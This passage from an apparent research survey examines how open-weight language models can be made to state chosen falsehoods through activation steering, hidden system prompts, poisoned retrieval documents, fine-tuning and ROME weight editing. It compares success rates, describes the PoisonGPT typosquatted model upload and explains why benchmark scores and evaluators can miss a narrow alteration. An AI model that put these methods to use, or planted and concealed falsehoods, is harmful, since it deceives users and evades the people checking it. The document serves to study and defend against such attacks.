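In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested more directly whether an attacker can make a model give one particular false answer, which a general fall in truthfulness does not show. They mainly studied models trained to notice steering, but they also steered the unmodified versions for comparison. They took 150 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one, and steered the model towards the wrong one. A trial succeeded only if the model produced the intended wrong answer, so evasion and unrelated errors both counted as failures.

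The unmodified models gave the intended answer in these shares of trials:

- Gemma 2 9B: 14.1%
- Qwen 2.5 32B: 21.2%
- Qwen 2.5 7B: 24.2%
- DeepSeek 7B: 33.0%
- Llama 3 8B: 33.0%

These rates are averages over six steering strengths, from fairly weak to very strong. An attacker would choose the strength that worked best, so the averages probably understate what an attack could achieve. However, models sometimes give plausible wrong answers without steering, and those would count as successes too. Model size does not explain the differences, since the most resistant model had 9 billion parameters and the 32-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

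Many of the failed attacks produced incoherent text rather than true answers. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. For an attacker, an incoherent reply is worse than a correct one, because it doesn't convey the falsehood and it shows the user that something is wrong.

### Why more strength stops helping

For an attack to work on one question, the reply has to be coherent and it has to contain the intended falsehood. The share of usable replies is

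Pr(coherent) × Pr(intended answer, given a coherent reply)

and greater strength pushes the two factors in opposite directions. Take the Canberra example again, in which a shift of 4.4 in the log-odds raised Sydney's probability from 10% to 90%. Suppose that 95% of replies are still coherent at that strength. Then about 86% of all replies are coherent and say Sydney. At half the strength, Sydney's probability is only 50%, so even with almost perfect coherence the attack works about half the time. At double the strength, Sydney's probability is almost 100%, but if only 45% of replies are coherent, the attack works 45% of the time. The coherence figures are invented, apart from the 45%, which matches Qwen's result above. The example shows why success should rise with strength, reach a peak and then fall.

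Experiments on other behaviours have found the same pattern. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including formatting habits, personality traits, deception, hallucination and the impersonation of famous people. As steering strength increased, the behaviour in most cases grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for models prompted to behave the same way. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers averaged 78.6 and 82.4 in the two models tested.

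In a much larger study, *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures by type. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 target concepts and 50 everyday prompts. A judge model labelled each response as too weakly steered to show the concept, successful, or so strongly steered that it no longer answered the prompt coherently. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels. Between 11% and 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and on how the researchers had made the steering vector. As steering strength rose, responses went from not showing the concept, to succeeding, to no longer answering the prompt coherently.

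Like the PopQA rates, these averages include many steering strengths that no competent attacker would use, so they show how often steering works at an arbitrary strength. Careful tuning would do better, but how much better depends on how wide the range of effective strengths is. For some concepts in Fan and colleagues' data, only a small range separated steering that was too weak from steering that made the output incoherent.

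### Making a model invent things

An attacker with no particular falsehood in mind could instead make a model more likely to make things up. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced steering vectors for character traits, including one for hallucination. Developers can use these vectors to monitor or suppress a trait, and attackers could use them to strengthen it.

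*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how well such vectors work when coherence is held constant. The researchers used the original method on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Averaged over the three traits, the steered models scored between 46 and 75 when the researchers let coherence drop to 80 out of 100. The scores fell to between 29 and 35 when the steered answers had to be as coherent as those of a model that was only instructed to show the trait. Instruction alone scored between 72 and 96.

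The same study also tested newer kinds of steering that imitate the effect of an instruction on the activations. When steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones, the best of these methods scored between 84 and 96 and beat the instruction in all three models. The early technique's weak results at making models fabricate therefore do not show a limit on steering in general. The scores average three traits, including hallucination, so the score for hallucination alone may be higher or lower.

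Bas and Novak found more alarming results with the older kind of vector. Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to strengthen in their tests, and steering raised its score by more than 60 points over prompting. This seems to contradict Heyman and Vandeputte, who found prompting far stronger than these vectors. Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. Bas and Novak's prompts only gave the model a short description of a role, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte's deliberately called for the trait, so the 60-point gain may reflect a weak prompt as much as strong steering. Bas and Novak also did not compare the two methods at equal coherence.

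The attack in *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) was designed to keep the model fluent. It caused large shifts in four behaviours, including hallucination, across several open-weight models, which remained highly coherent and kept their general capabilities. This agrees with the results for newer methods in Heyman and Vandeputte's study. Steering too strongly still ruins a model's text, but better-designed methods can steer more strongly before that happens.

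None of these scores counts false statements. A trait score rates how strongly an answer shows a tendency to invent, which is related to falsity but not the same. Coherence scores can also be ambiguous. The judge's instructions in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of how steering affects strategic choices, allow a completely incorrect answer to receive 100 for coherence. A fluent falsehood, the outcome an attacker would want, could therefore earn full marks. But the same instructions describe an answer worth 100 as one with no hallucinations, so a judge could also mark down a clearly written invention.

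### Replacing "can't tell" with an answer

Many confident falsehoods are answers to questions that a model should decline. Hashmi and colleagues studied such questions in diffusion language models, using an attack that adjusts its strength as it runs. They took ambiguous questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A typical question describes two job candidates without giving their qualifications and asks which one is better suited. The correct answer is that there is not enough information.

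In the main test, on the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model, the researchers steered answers towards the option that named a Black person. Unsteered, the model chose this option 12.8% of the time and the other person 11.0% of the time, a gap of 1.8 points. The attack raised these figures to 30.4% and 13.8%, a gap of 16.7 points after rounding. Correct replies that the question gave too little information fell from 76.3% to 48.1%, and another 7.8% of outputs under attack were invalid. On a second benchmark, which asks questions about stigmatised groups, the attack raised the share of stigmatising answers from 17.6% to 58.1%.

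Most of the attack's effect came from adjusting the steering strength. When the researchers used the same vector at a constant strength equal to the attack's average, the gap was only 3.5 points and 20.8% of outputs were invalid. A constant strength is too weak for some questions and so strong for others that the model gives invalid outputs.

The results were uneven, however. The model's response depended heavily on the order of the choices. The gap was 39.5 points when the target was the first of the three options, but averaged only 5.3 when it came second or third. The attack shifted answers by 37 points when it targeted older people. When it targeted Asian, Latino or White people, it produced so many invalid outputs that the researchers classed those runs as failures. The attack moved a second model, Dream-7B, by 4.2 points. In a third, LLaDA-MoE, constant steering worked slightly better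 than the adaptive attack.

The loss of "can't tell" answers is the important change for confident falsehood. Steering changed both what the model answered and how readily it admitted ignorance in the same trials, whereas the studies of truth and doubt directions had tested these effects only separately. However, the claims were unsupported rather than false, and the model chose a letter from a list. Hashmi and colleagues did not test free text, where the model could add a caveat to its choice.

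### Why results differ between concepts and models

One explanation is that some steering vectors capture their target better than others. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, five of them about truthfulness. For each set, they measured how much the gap between the scores of the wanted and unwanted answers changed per unit of steering strength. In the Canberra example, this is the slope of the line relating log-odds to steering strength.

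The best predictor of this slope was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the steering vector, Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances within the two contrasting sets of activations, and tr sums the variance over all dimensions. If the two sets' averages are 3 units apart and each set has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 9/2, or 4.5. If each set's total variance is 9 instead, the ratio falls to 0.5 because the sets overlap much more.

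Across all the models and question sets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial data in which they knew the true direction of the target feature. The ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector lined up with that direction. So steering may work best when the texts used to make the vector differ only in the intended feature. This would matter for falsehood because truth has both general and subject-specific directions, and a vector that mixes them could be a poor match for the direction that controls a given answer. The evidence is correlational, and the study did not check whether the steered models stayed fluent.

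Bas and Novak looked for a similar link across their 50 behaviours and found none, with a correlation of −0.05. But they measured the difference between the two sets of examples without dividing it by the spread within each set. As the example above shows, the same difference can go with a high ratio or a low one. They also scored free text, where heavy steering lowers the score by making the text incoherent.

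How well steering works also depends on what it targets. In Bas and Novak's study, steering matched prompting on personality traits and on misaligned behaviours such as deception, but did much worse at impersonating public figures, scoring 51.4 against 89.1. They conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but is poor at supplying knowledge. If so, it would be easier to make a model generally unreliable than to make it state a chosen falsehood. However, impersonating Marie Curie is weak evidence about stating one wrong fact, because the model must also imitate her voice and know her biography. The PopQA result is more direct evidence, and it shows that steering towards a chosen answer sometimes works.

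Even a well-made vector may need a different strength for each model. In Fan and colleagues' data, the useful range of strengths for one kind of vector differed more than twentyfold between models. Steering toward surface features of a text, such as emojis or capital letters, succeeded in 7% to 15% of trials, while steering toward broader concepts, such as asking a clarifying question or adopting a persona, succeeded in 13% to 30%. A classifier given only the activations for the first few tokens could often predict whether a response would turn out too weak, successful or incoherent, even for concepts absent from its training data.

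Fluency also varies by model. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the hallucination vector to suppress hallucination, the opposite of an attack. At the highest strength, coherence stayed above 89% in Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters but fell to 40% in Llama 3.1 8B. Small changes in settings can matter just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used steering to restore honesty under malicious instructions. One method it tested worked well at its best setting but much worse at nearby settings.

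This unreliability hurts a host less than someone who uploads an altered file, because the host can watch the results and adjust the strength.

### What the tests leave out

A full test of confident falsehood would measure, in the same trials, whether the answer is false, whether it is the falsehood the attacker chose, whether the text is fluent, whether the model hedges, and whether people believe the answer. To show that the attack is precise, the test would also have to check that answers to other questions stay the same.

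The existing tests cover different parts of this list. Wang and Shu measured whether answers were false and used informativeness as a rough sign that the model had committed to an answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured whether the model gave the chosen wrong answer and recorded incoherent output, but their success rate does not show how the same steering would affect answers to unrelated questions. Hashmi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the chosen answer, invalid output and abstention. None of the three studies measured whether the model's wording expressed doubt or asked people whether they believed the answers.

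Results from separate studies cannot fill the gap, because the same steering affects all five at once. A steering strength that produces the intended answer in a third of trials might also make some of those answers hesitant or odd, so fewer than a third would deceive anyone. Or it might also remove the model's caveats, which would make the false answers more convincing.

The choice of models also limits these findings. The free-text tests of falsehood or hallucination by Wang and Shu, Fonseca Rivera and Africa, Bas and Novak, and Heyman and Vandeputte used only models from 2024 or earlier, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Later work covers the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and diffusion models from 2025, but it either used multiple-choice questions or steered towards concepts unrelated to truth. None of the free-text tests used a reasoning model, which is trained to work through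 a problem at length before answering. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to correct a false answer, but it could also produce plausible arguments for that answer.

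## Other ways to make an open-weight model state falsehoods

Steering often fails to produce a chosen falsehood, but someone who controls a copy of a model can use other methods, such as giving it hidden instructions, planting false documents in the sources it searches, training it further, or editing a single fact it has learned. Steering adds to the danger only where it does something these methods can't, or does it better.

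### Hidden instructions and false documents

A system prompt is text that a host places before the user's question, usually to set the model's role and tone. Users normally don't see it, so a host can use it to request false answers without their knowledge. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to instruct five models to answer health questions wrongly but with authority. Each model answered ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation, including claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. The open-weight Llama 3.2-90B Vision and three closed models gave false answers all 20 times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times.

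Those models date from 2024, and safeguards have since improved on some platforms. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted every request for health disinformation on their public platforms, while four competitors had substantial weaknesses. But a host can choose an open-weight model that complies. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation researchers requested.

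Many services use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents before the model answers and put the passages they find into the prompt. An attacker who can add a false document to that collection can make the model state falsehoods without having access to the model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, warn that outdated or biased documents can influence the answers of such systems.

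The closest measurements come from experiments that put the falsehood directly into the prompt. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which adopted 91% to 95% of the individual false facts. On questions that required combining several facts, the model gave the answer implied by the false facts 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the technique. A real attack would probably succeed less often, because the search has to find the false document and may also find others that contradict it.

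### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new text, so an attacker can train the model on material that treats a falsehood as true. The attacker may instead be able to manipulate the data that someone else trains a model on. *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites work by Alber and colleagues showing that medical models are vulnerable to this.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of fine-tuning with other methods. They planted 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time, using a persuasive system prompt, edits to the weights, or fine-tuning on documents consistent with the claim. Some claims were plausible, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, and others were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

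Both prompting and fine-tuning affected the model's work on related tasks, such as writing software for an oven after the researchers had planted a false baking temperature for cakes. When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the false claim, while fine-tuned ones mostly kept it through a four-turn debate with another model and sometimes argued back with supporting details. Blatant falsehoods were easier to dislodge. The model fine-tuned on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

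Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, on six false claims and told it to think critically before answering. Longer reasoning did not consistently make the model less likely to affirm the claims. Once it had reached an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. These results are stronger evidence of confident falsehood than any steering test has produced, because the models defended the false claims as well as stating them.

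### How an edit changes one fact

Knowledge editing treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object:

(Australia, capital, Canberra) becomes (Australia, capital, Sydney)

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe three families of methods for making a model state a new fact. The first keeps the fact outside the weights, in a separate memory or in the prompt. The second trains another network to predict the weight changes that will produce the new answer. The third finds the weights most closely associated with the fact and changes them directly. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is in this family and appears in most of the attack studies.

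ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads the subject, it computes a vector k, called the key. Multiplying the key by the matrix gives a vector v = Wk, called the value, which carries information about the subject. To replace that value with a new one, v\*, the edit changes the matrix. In simplified form,

W\* = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v\*. For a different key q, the output changes by

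(v\* − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

The last fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles, so the other subject receives none of the shift, while at 0.1 it receives a tenth. The full method also accounts for how keys vary in ordinary text.

The shift from an edit therefore depends on how closely the text matches the edited subject, so editing suits a single planted fact better than a constant steering vector does. The targeting is imperfect, because similar subjects can have overlapping keys. Questions about Australia's currency or population may also retrieve the new value, since the key comes from the subject. The new value therefore has to change the capital and leave everything else about the country intact.

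### How often edits work

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, ran an early systematic test of editing as an attack. Their five models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are out of date. They compared three methods: ROME, a limited form of fine-tuning, and stating the falsehood in the prompt. For the false claim that vaccines contain microchips, the direct question was "What do vaccines contain?", the rephrased question asked what people claim vaccines contain, and the test of implications asked what immunizations contain. The implications test is undemanding because it only replaces "vaccines" with a near-synonym.

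The table gives the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were false for the direct question, the rephrasing and the implication, in that order. Common falsehoods are about everyday knowledge, while obscure ones use specialist terms, as in "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

| Method | Common falsehoods | Obscure falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit (ROME) | 90%, 70%, 72% | 52%, 47%, 29% |
| Fine-tuning | 88%, 72%, 86% | 67%, 62%, 62% |
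| Falsehood stated in the prompt | 76%, 65%, 66% | 60%, 61%, 33% |

In every model except Llama-3-8B, stating the falsehood in the prompt worked best on every test of common falsehoods. Averaged over all five models, the prompt produced the false answer to 92% of direct questions about these falsehoods, the weight edit to 74% and fine-tuning to 60%. The weight edit transferred especially poorly to the implications of obscure falsehoods, averaging 16%.

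Han and colleagues tested a ROME-style edit on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, all released by 2024, using 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar. Each attack altered about 1.1% of the model's weights. On average, the correct completion became less probable and the false one much more probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The falsehoods also appeared in longer text. After an edit, GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, described nitroprusside, a blood-pressure drug, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. In another test, false statements based on questions from the US medical licensing exam changed 36% of Llama-3-8B's answers. That figure counts every changed answer, whether or not it became wrong.

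The most important later correction concerns how researchers score edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual tests give the model help that no real user would provide. When they score each token of an answer, they supply the intended answer's earlier tokens, even if the model would have written something else. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the intended one. If an edited model wrote "Sydney, or rather Canberra", the test would score only "Sydney" and count a complete success.

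Without this help, six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of questions in Llama-2-7B, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. ROME did better than average, but its success rate on everyday questions in Llama-3-8B still fell from 98.7% to 69.1%. Those edits inserted correct answers that the model had not known, but Yang and colleagues also tested edits from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false statements. With these edits, ROME produced the planted answer to 87.7% of direct questions but only 49.1% of rephrased ones. If an attacker cannot predict how users will word a question, many users will probably not get the planted answer.

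The correction applies more to the earlier study by Han and colleagues, whose main success rate counted matching tokens, one of the practices that Yang and colleagues criticise. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's response matched the falsehood in meaning, which is closer to realistic use.

Adding many falsehoods makes editing less reliable. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate was only about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row. This limit may be temporary, because *DynEdit* (2026) presents a method designed for long sequences of edits. The paper acknowledges that the method could make manipulation easier.

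Planted facts also tend to have little effect on a model's answers to related questions. In Mao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, ROME succeeded on 99% of single-fact questions, but raised the share of multi-step questions answered as intended only from 16% to 21%. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that an edit often planted one consequence of a claim without making the rest consistent. However, they split each detailed story into many single-sentence edits, which is harder than changing one fact.

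### What evaluators noticed

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make a single edit to GPT-J, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a name one letter different from the original developer's. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, but ToxiGen does not test factual knowledge.

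Huynh and Hardouin also did not report that any independent evaluators examined the model before they revealed what they had done. Hugging Face then disabled the upload. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page said that the model was for research and did not come from the real developer, but not that it contained a falsehood. Huynh and Hardouin's company was also promoting a tool for proving where models come from, so it had an interest in making the threat look serious.

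Chen and colleagues checked more broadly for side effects by running four general benchmarks on Llama-3-8B after a single edit and averaging the results over five edits. With ROME, the score on yes-or-no knowledge questions fell from 62.4% to 61.1%, and the other three scores changed by less than a point. Edits that corrected real errors produced similar scores, so these benchmarks could not be used to tell malicious edits from helpful ones. The mathematics benchmark was probably uninformative, since its starting score of 99.6% is implausibly high for a model of that size and age.

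Mao and colleagues later reported a similar pattern in the same model. Their figures for biased edits are identical to Chen and colleagues' and so are not independent evidence, but their results for false facts are different and also show mostly small changes.

Evaluators might notice more if they asked other factual questions. In Mao and colleagues' tests, ROME left only 42% of unrelated answers unchanged in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Mistral-7B. Putting the falsehood in the prompt, along with examples, left 55% to 66% of them unchanged across three models. But Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits in two of the same model families. These results conflict, so it is unclear whether a handful of ordinary questions would expose an edited model.

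An edit can also change a model's behaviour on subjects its maker did not intend to affect, and the model can still pass general tests of knowledge. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to add one sexist statement to Llama-3-8B, the model also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation.

Han and colleagues checked for side effects mainly by measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text, and found no change. A doctor with 12 years of experience checked only the test questions, and 47 of the 50 examined matched the intended false statement. Han and colleagues did not report whether doctors or patients would have noticed that the model's answers were wrong.

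### The methods compared

No study has tested all five methods on the same falsehoods, so the table combines results from different models and question sets. Cells marked † are inferred from how the method works. In the other cells, at least the main point comes from measurement.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Precision | Persistence | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | The text placed before users' questions† | Writing the instructions† | Can target one claim, but may affect unrelated answers | Lasts while the prompt is in use; often fails when challenged | Readable text that users can often extract |
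| False documents in retrieval | A collection that the system searches† | Writing and placing the documents† | Limited to questions that bring up the documents† | Until someone removes the documents† | The documents and any citations to them† |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or someone else's training data† | Highest: usually hundreds of examples or more | Spreads to related topics | Stays in the file; mostly survives challenge | A changed weights file† |
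| Knowledge editing | The weights† | Often one example per fact; ten facts in under three minutes | Targets one fact; studies disagree about side effects | Stays in the file; fails when challenged | Few changed weights; little effect on general benchmarks |
| Steering | The running code, or the saved weights for a constant vector† | Two sets of texts and little computing† | Low; effects vary from question to question | Lasts while the code runs, or stays in the file† | Incoherent text if too strong; no readable instruction† |

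The requirements listed for editing and fine-tuning come from Youssef and colleagues, whose timing is for a 7-billion-parameter model. The entry on steering's precision is based on the PopQA results and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which found that steering's effect varied widely between individual test questions, even when the average shift was in the intended direction.

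### When a prompt is enough

Steering may seem unnecessary if a host can get false answers by asking for them. Modi and colleagues needed only instructions to make four models give false answers every time, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that instructions produced unwanted traits more strongly than the early kind of steering did. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, for psychological traits, example-based prompting won more often than steering or fine-tuning in open-ended comparisons. A prompt can also name the exact falsehood, which is difficult to do with a steering vector.

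However, a prompt is text that users can often get the model to reveal. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that more than 80% of the applications tested on each platform leaked their system prompts. About half of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions against revealing the prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that an automated agent extracted the prompts of all 41 models it was tested on, 23 of them open-weight.

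People who can read a prompt may quickly spot a slanted instruction in it. In 2025, users noticed that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reversed this change to the prompt after users pointed it out. Because xAI makes these prompts public, the case doesn't show how easily a secret prompt would leak.

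A prompt can also lose its effect during a conversation. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, prompted models often dropped the false claim when another model argued against it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) found that steering was generally more robust than prompting, and that turning a prompt into a steering vector worked better than the prompt itself. But those tests included prompts that told the model to behave responsibly, and they did not show that a steered falsehood would survive an argument. Nobody has run Slocum and colleagues' debate test on steered models.

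These weaknesses of prompts give an attacker a reason to hide the change inside the model, but not necessarily to use steering. Like steering, fine-tuning and knowledge editing leave no instruction to leak, and there is better evidence that they can plant a chosen falsehood. They look like the stronger options for an attacker who redistributes an altered model file. A system prompt is of little use to that attacker because the next host can replace it.

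Steering has a clearer advantage for an attacker who controls the running code and expects others to inspect both the prompt and the weights file. A dishonest host could steer the model for some users and not others without changing the prompt or the weights. Steering has the same advantage for an intruder who can alter the activations but not the weights or the prompt. It can also change more than a single fact. For example, the attack by Hashmi and colleagues changes how often the model admits that it doesn't know.

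## How an altered model reaches users and what they notice

Steering can alter a model's behavior without changing the prompt or the weights file. Whether that helps an attacker depends on who is between the altered model and its users, and what those people can inspect.

### Four routes

An attacker who uploads an altered model to a model-sharing site has to deceive the developer who downloads it. That developer's users then get the false answers from a company they may have good reason to trust. The developer can check the uploader's name, the model's description, the file and the answers to any number of test questions. Huynh and Hardouin edited a model to give a false answer about the moon landing and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name. A developer who noticed the missing "h" would have known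 the model was a fake.

A file openly presented as a new version is harder to judge. People constantly publish modified models, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Differences from the original don't prove tampering, because the developer expects a new version to differ. The developer also can't check the file by repeating the training. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, even from a fully published recipe.

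A dishonest hosted service deceives the customer and the customer's own users, who can't inspect the weights, the running code or the hidden prompt. But if the host claims to run a known open-weight model, the customer can download the original, ask it the same questions and compare the answers. Different answers would not prove steering, because honest hosts also add system prompts, compress models to save money and sample answers at random.

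If an intruder has compromised the server, the host is a victim too. An honest host can inspect everything, including the serving software, staff access records and activations.

The last route is a shared steering file. A developer who wants some harmless effect, such as shorter answers, downloads a steering vector or the contrasting texts for computing one. Developers apply the steering themselves, so the attacker needs no access to the weights or the server. The developer can read the texts and test the steered model, but the vector is a long list of numbers and is hard to interpret by reading it. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that an attacker can corrupt shared steering data, though their tests targeted refusals rather than truthfulness.

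### Documented cases

The sources consulted report no confirmed case in which someone used activation steering to spread falsehoods. Huynh and Hardouin's upload was only a demonstration.

The closest real case involves a Russian influence network. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 new websites to the network that year, most of them posing as local news outlets. The security company concluded that the network was probably using its own servers to write articles with an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, altered to refuse fewer requests. The evidence is circumstantial. One published article contained stray model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, and the network's likely operator showed a script for running local models in a television interview. He had also said he asked a Russian state news agency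 for articles to train models on.

An altered open-weight model therefore probably helped to spread falsehoods, but this case differs from an attack on truthfulness, where the victim is the person asking the model questions. The people running this model weren't deceived, since they wanted slanted articles and got them, and the people who read the articles never used the model.

The lack of confirmed steering attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened if such attacks rarely become public. Suppose five attacks had happened, each with an independent 50% chance of becoming public. The chance that all five stayed hidden would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so hearing of none would be good evidence that they hadn't happened. If each had only a 10% chance of becoming public, all five would stay hidden 59% of the time.

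Nobody knows how often these attacks are detected, but the rate is probably low for careful ones. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models and that researchers struggle to track where they spread and how people use them. A user who spots a false answer will probably blame ordinary hallucination. The lack of reported attacks is therefore reasonable evidence against large, clumsy campaigns, which would produce a lot of visible nonsense, but weak evidence against small, careful ones. It may also mean that attackers prefer easier methods, such as hidden prompts.

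### Why a benchmark score can miss the change

Suppose someone alters a model to give false answers to 0.5% of questions, and an evaluator tests it on 560 benchmark questions drawn at random from the same range. On average, the alteration will affect 2.8 of them and lower the score by at most half a percentage point. The drop will usually be smaller, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway.

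The choice of questions matters much more. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the sampling error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 560) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points, nearly four times the largest expected effect of the alteration. To cut the sampling error to a quarter of a point, so that a half-point fall would stand out, the evaluator would need about 33,600 questions.

A stricter pass mark doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator rejected every model that scored below 69.5%, about 40% of unaltered models with a true accuracy of 70% would fail. An altered model whose true accuracy had dropped to 69.5% would fail about 50% of the time, so the test would barely distinguish the two. Huynh and Hardouin describe the same trade-off between accepting healthy models and rejecting malicious ones for a site that screens uploads.

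An evaluator who has the original model can do better by asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. If neither model samples its answers at random, the choice of questions adds no noise to the comparison, and an alteration that affects 0.5% of questions should change about three of 560 answers. There is still a 6% chance (0.995⁵⁶⁰) that the test contains no affected question. A single planted fact that changes the answer to one question in 10,000 is much harder to find, because the chance that any of the 560 answers differs is only about 5%.

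These calculations apply to narrow alterations. Steering that damages answers on every subject would noticeably lower the score on an ordinary benchmark.

### What can give the change away

Incoherent text is the easiest sign of alteration to notice, and overly strong steering produces a lot of it. Recorded Future notes that another alteration, removing a model's refusals, can make it worse at following instructions. The Russian network's sites published several of the model's stray messages, including a request for clarification. Better proofreading would have caught these, so they are as much evidence of careless editing as of a clumsy model.

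Follow-up questions can expose a fluent falsehood. An edited model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may still place the parliament in Canberra, and a steered one may get related facts wrong. However, unaltered models also contradict themselves, and a user would already have to be suspicious to ask the right question.

Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to its target. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 harmful requests that they refused when unsteered. They then steered the models with 1,000 random vectors. On average, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4.6% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 3.8%. At the same strength, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell by less than 1%.

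Vectors with a recognisable meaning had similar side effects. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 of them on Llama, each representing a feature of the model's activations, such as "brand identity". Of these, 817 made the model comply with at least one of 100 harmful requests. A tester who knew that the original model refused all of those requests could have noticed a change in most cases, but the other 183 vectors would have passed this test.

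Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found a comparable effect when they steered three models towards answering in JSON, a structured data format. The share of valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points, but on average the models also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. The paper's conference version reports that steering towards truthfulness also weakened refusals. This suggests that truthfulness and refusal are not fully separate in the activations, so steering away from the truth might also change what a model refuses.

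These figures come from models that date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates may not hold for newer ones. Glass and colleagues found that steering can still remove refusals from a 2025 model, but they did so deliberately, not as a side effect. Nobody in these studies steered a model towards falsehood, so the size of the side effects in that case is unknown.

### How expressed confidence changes reliance

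Most users will never run tests like these. They decide whether to use an answer based partly on how sure it sounds.

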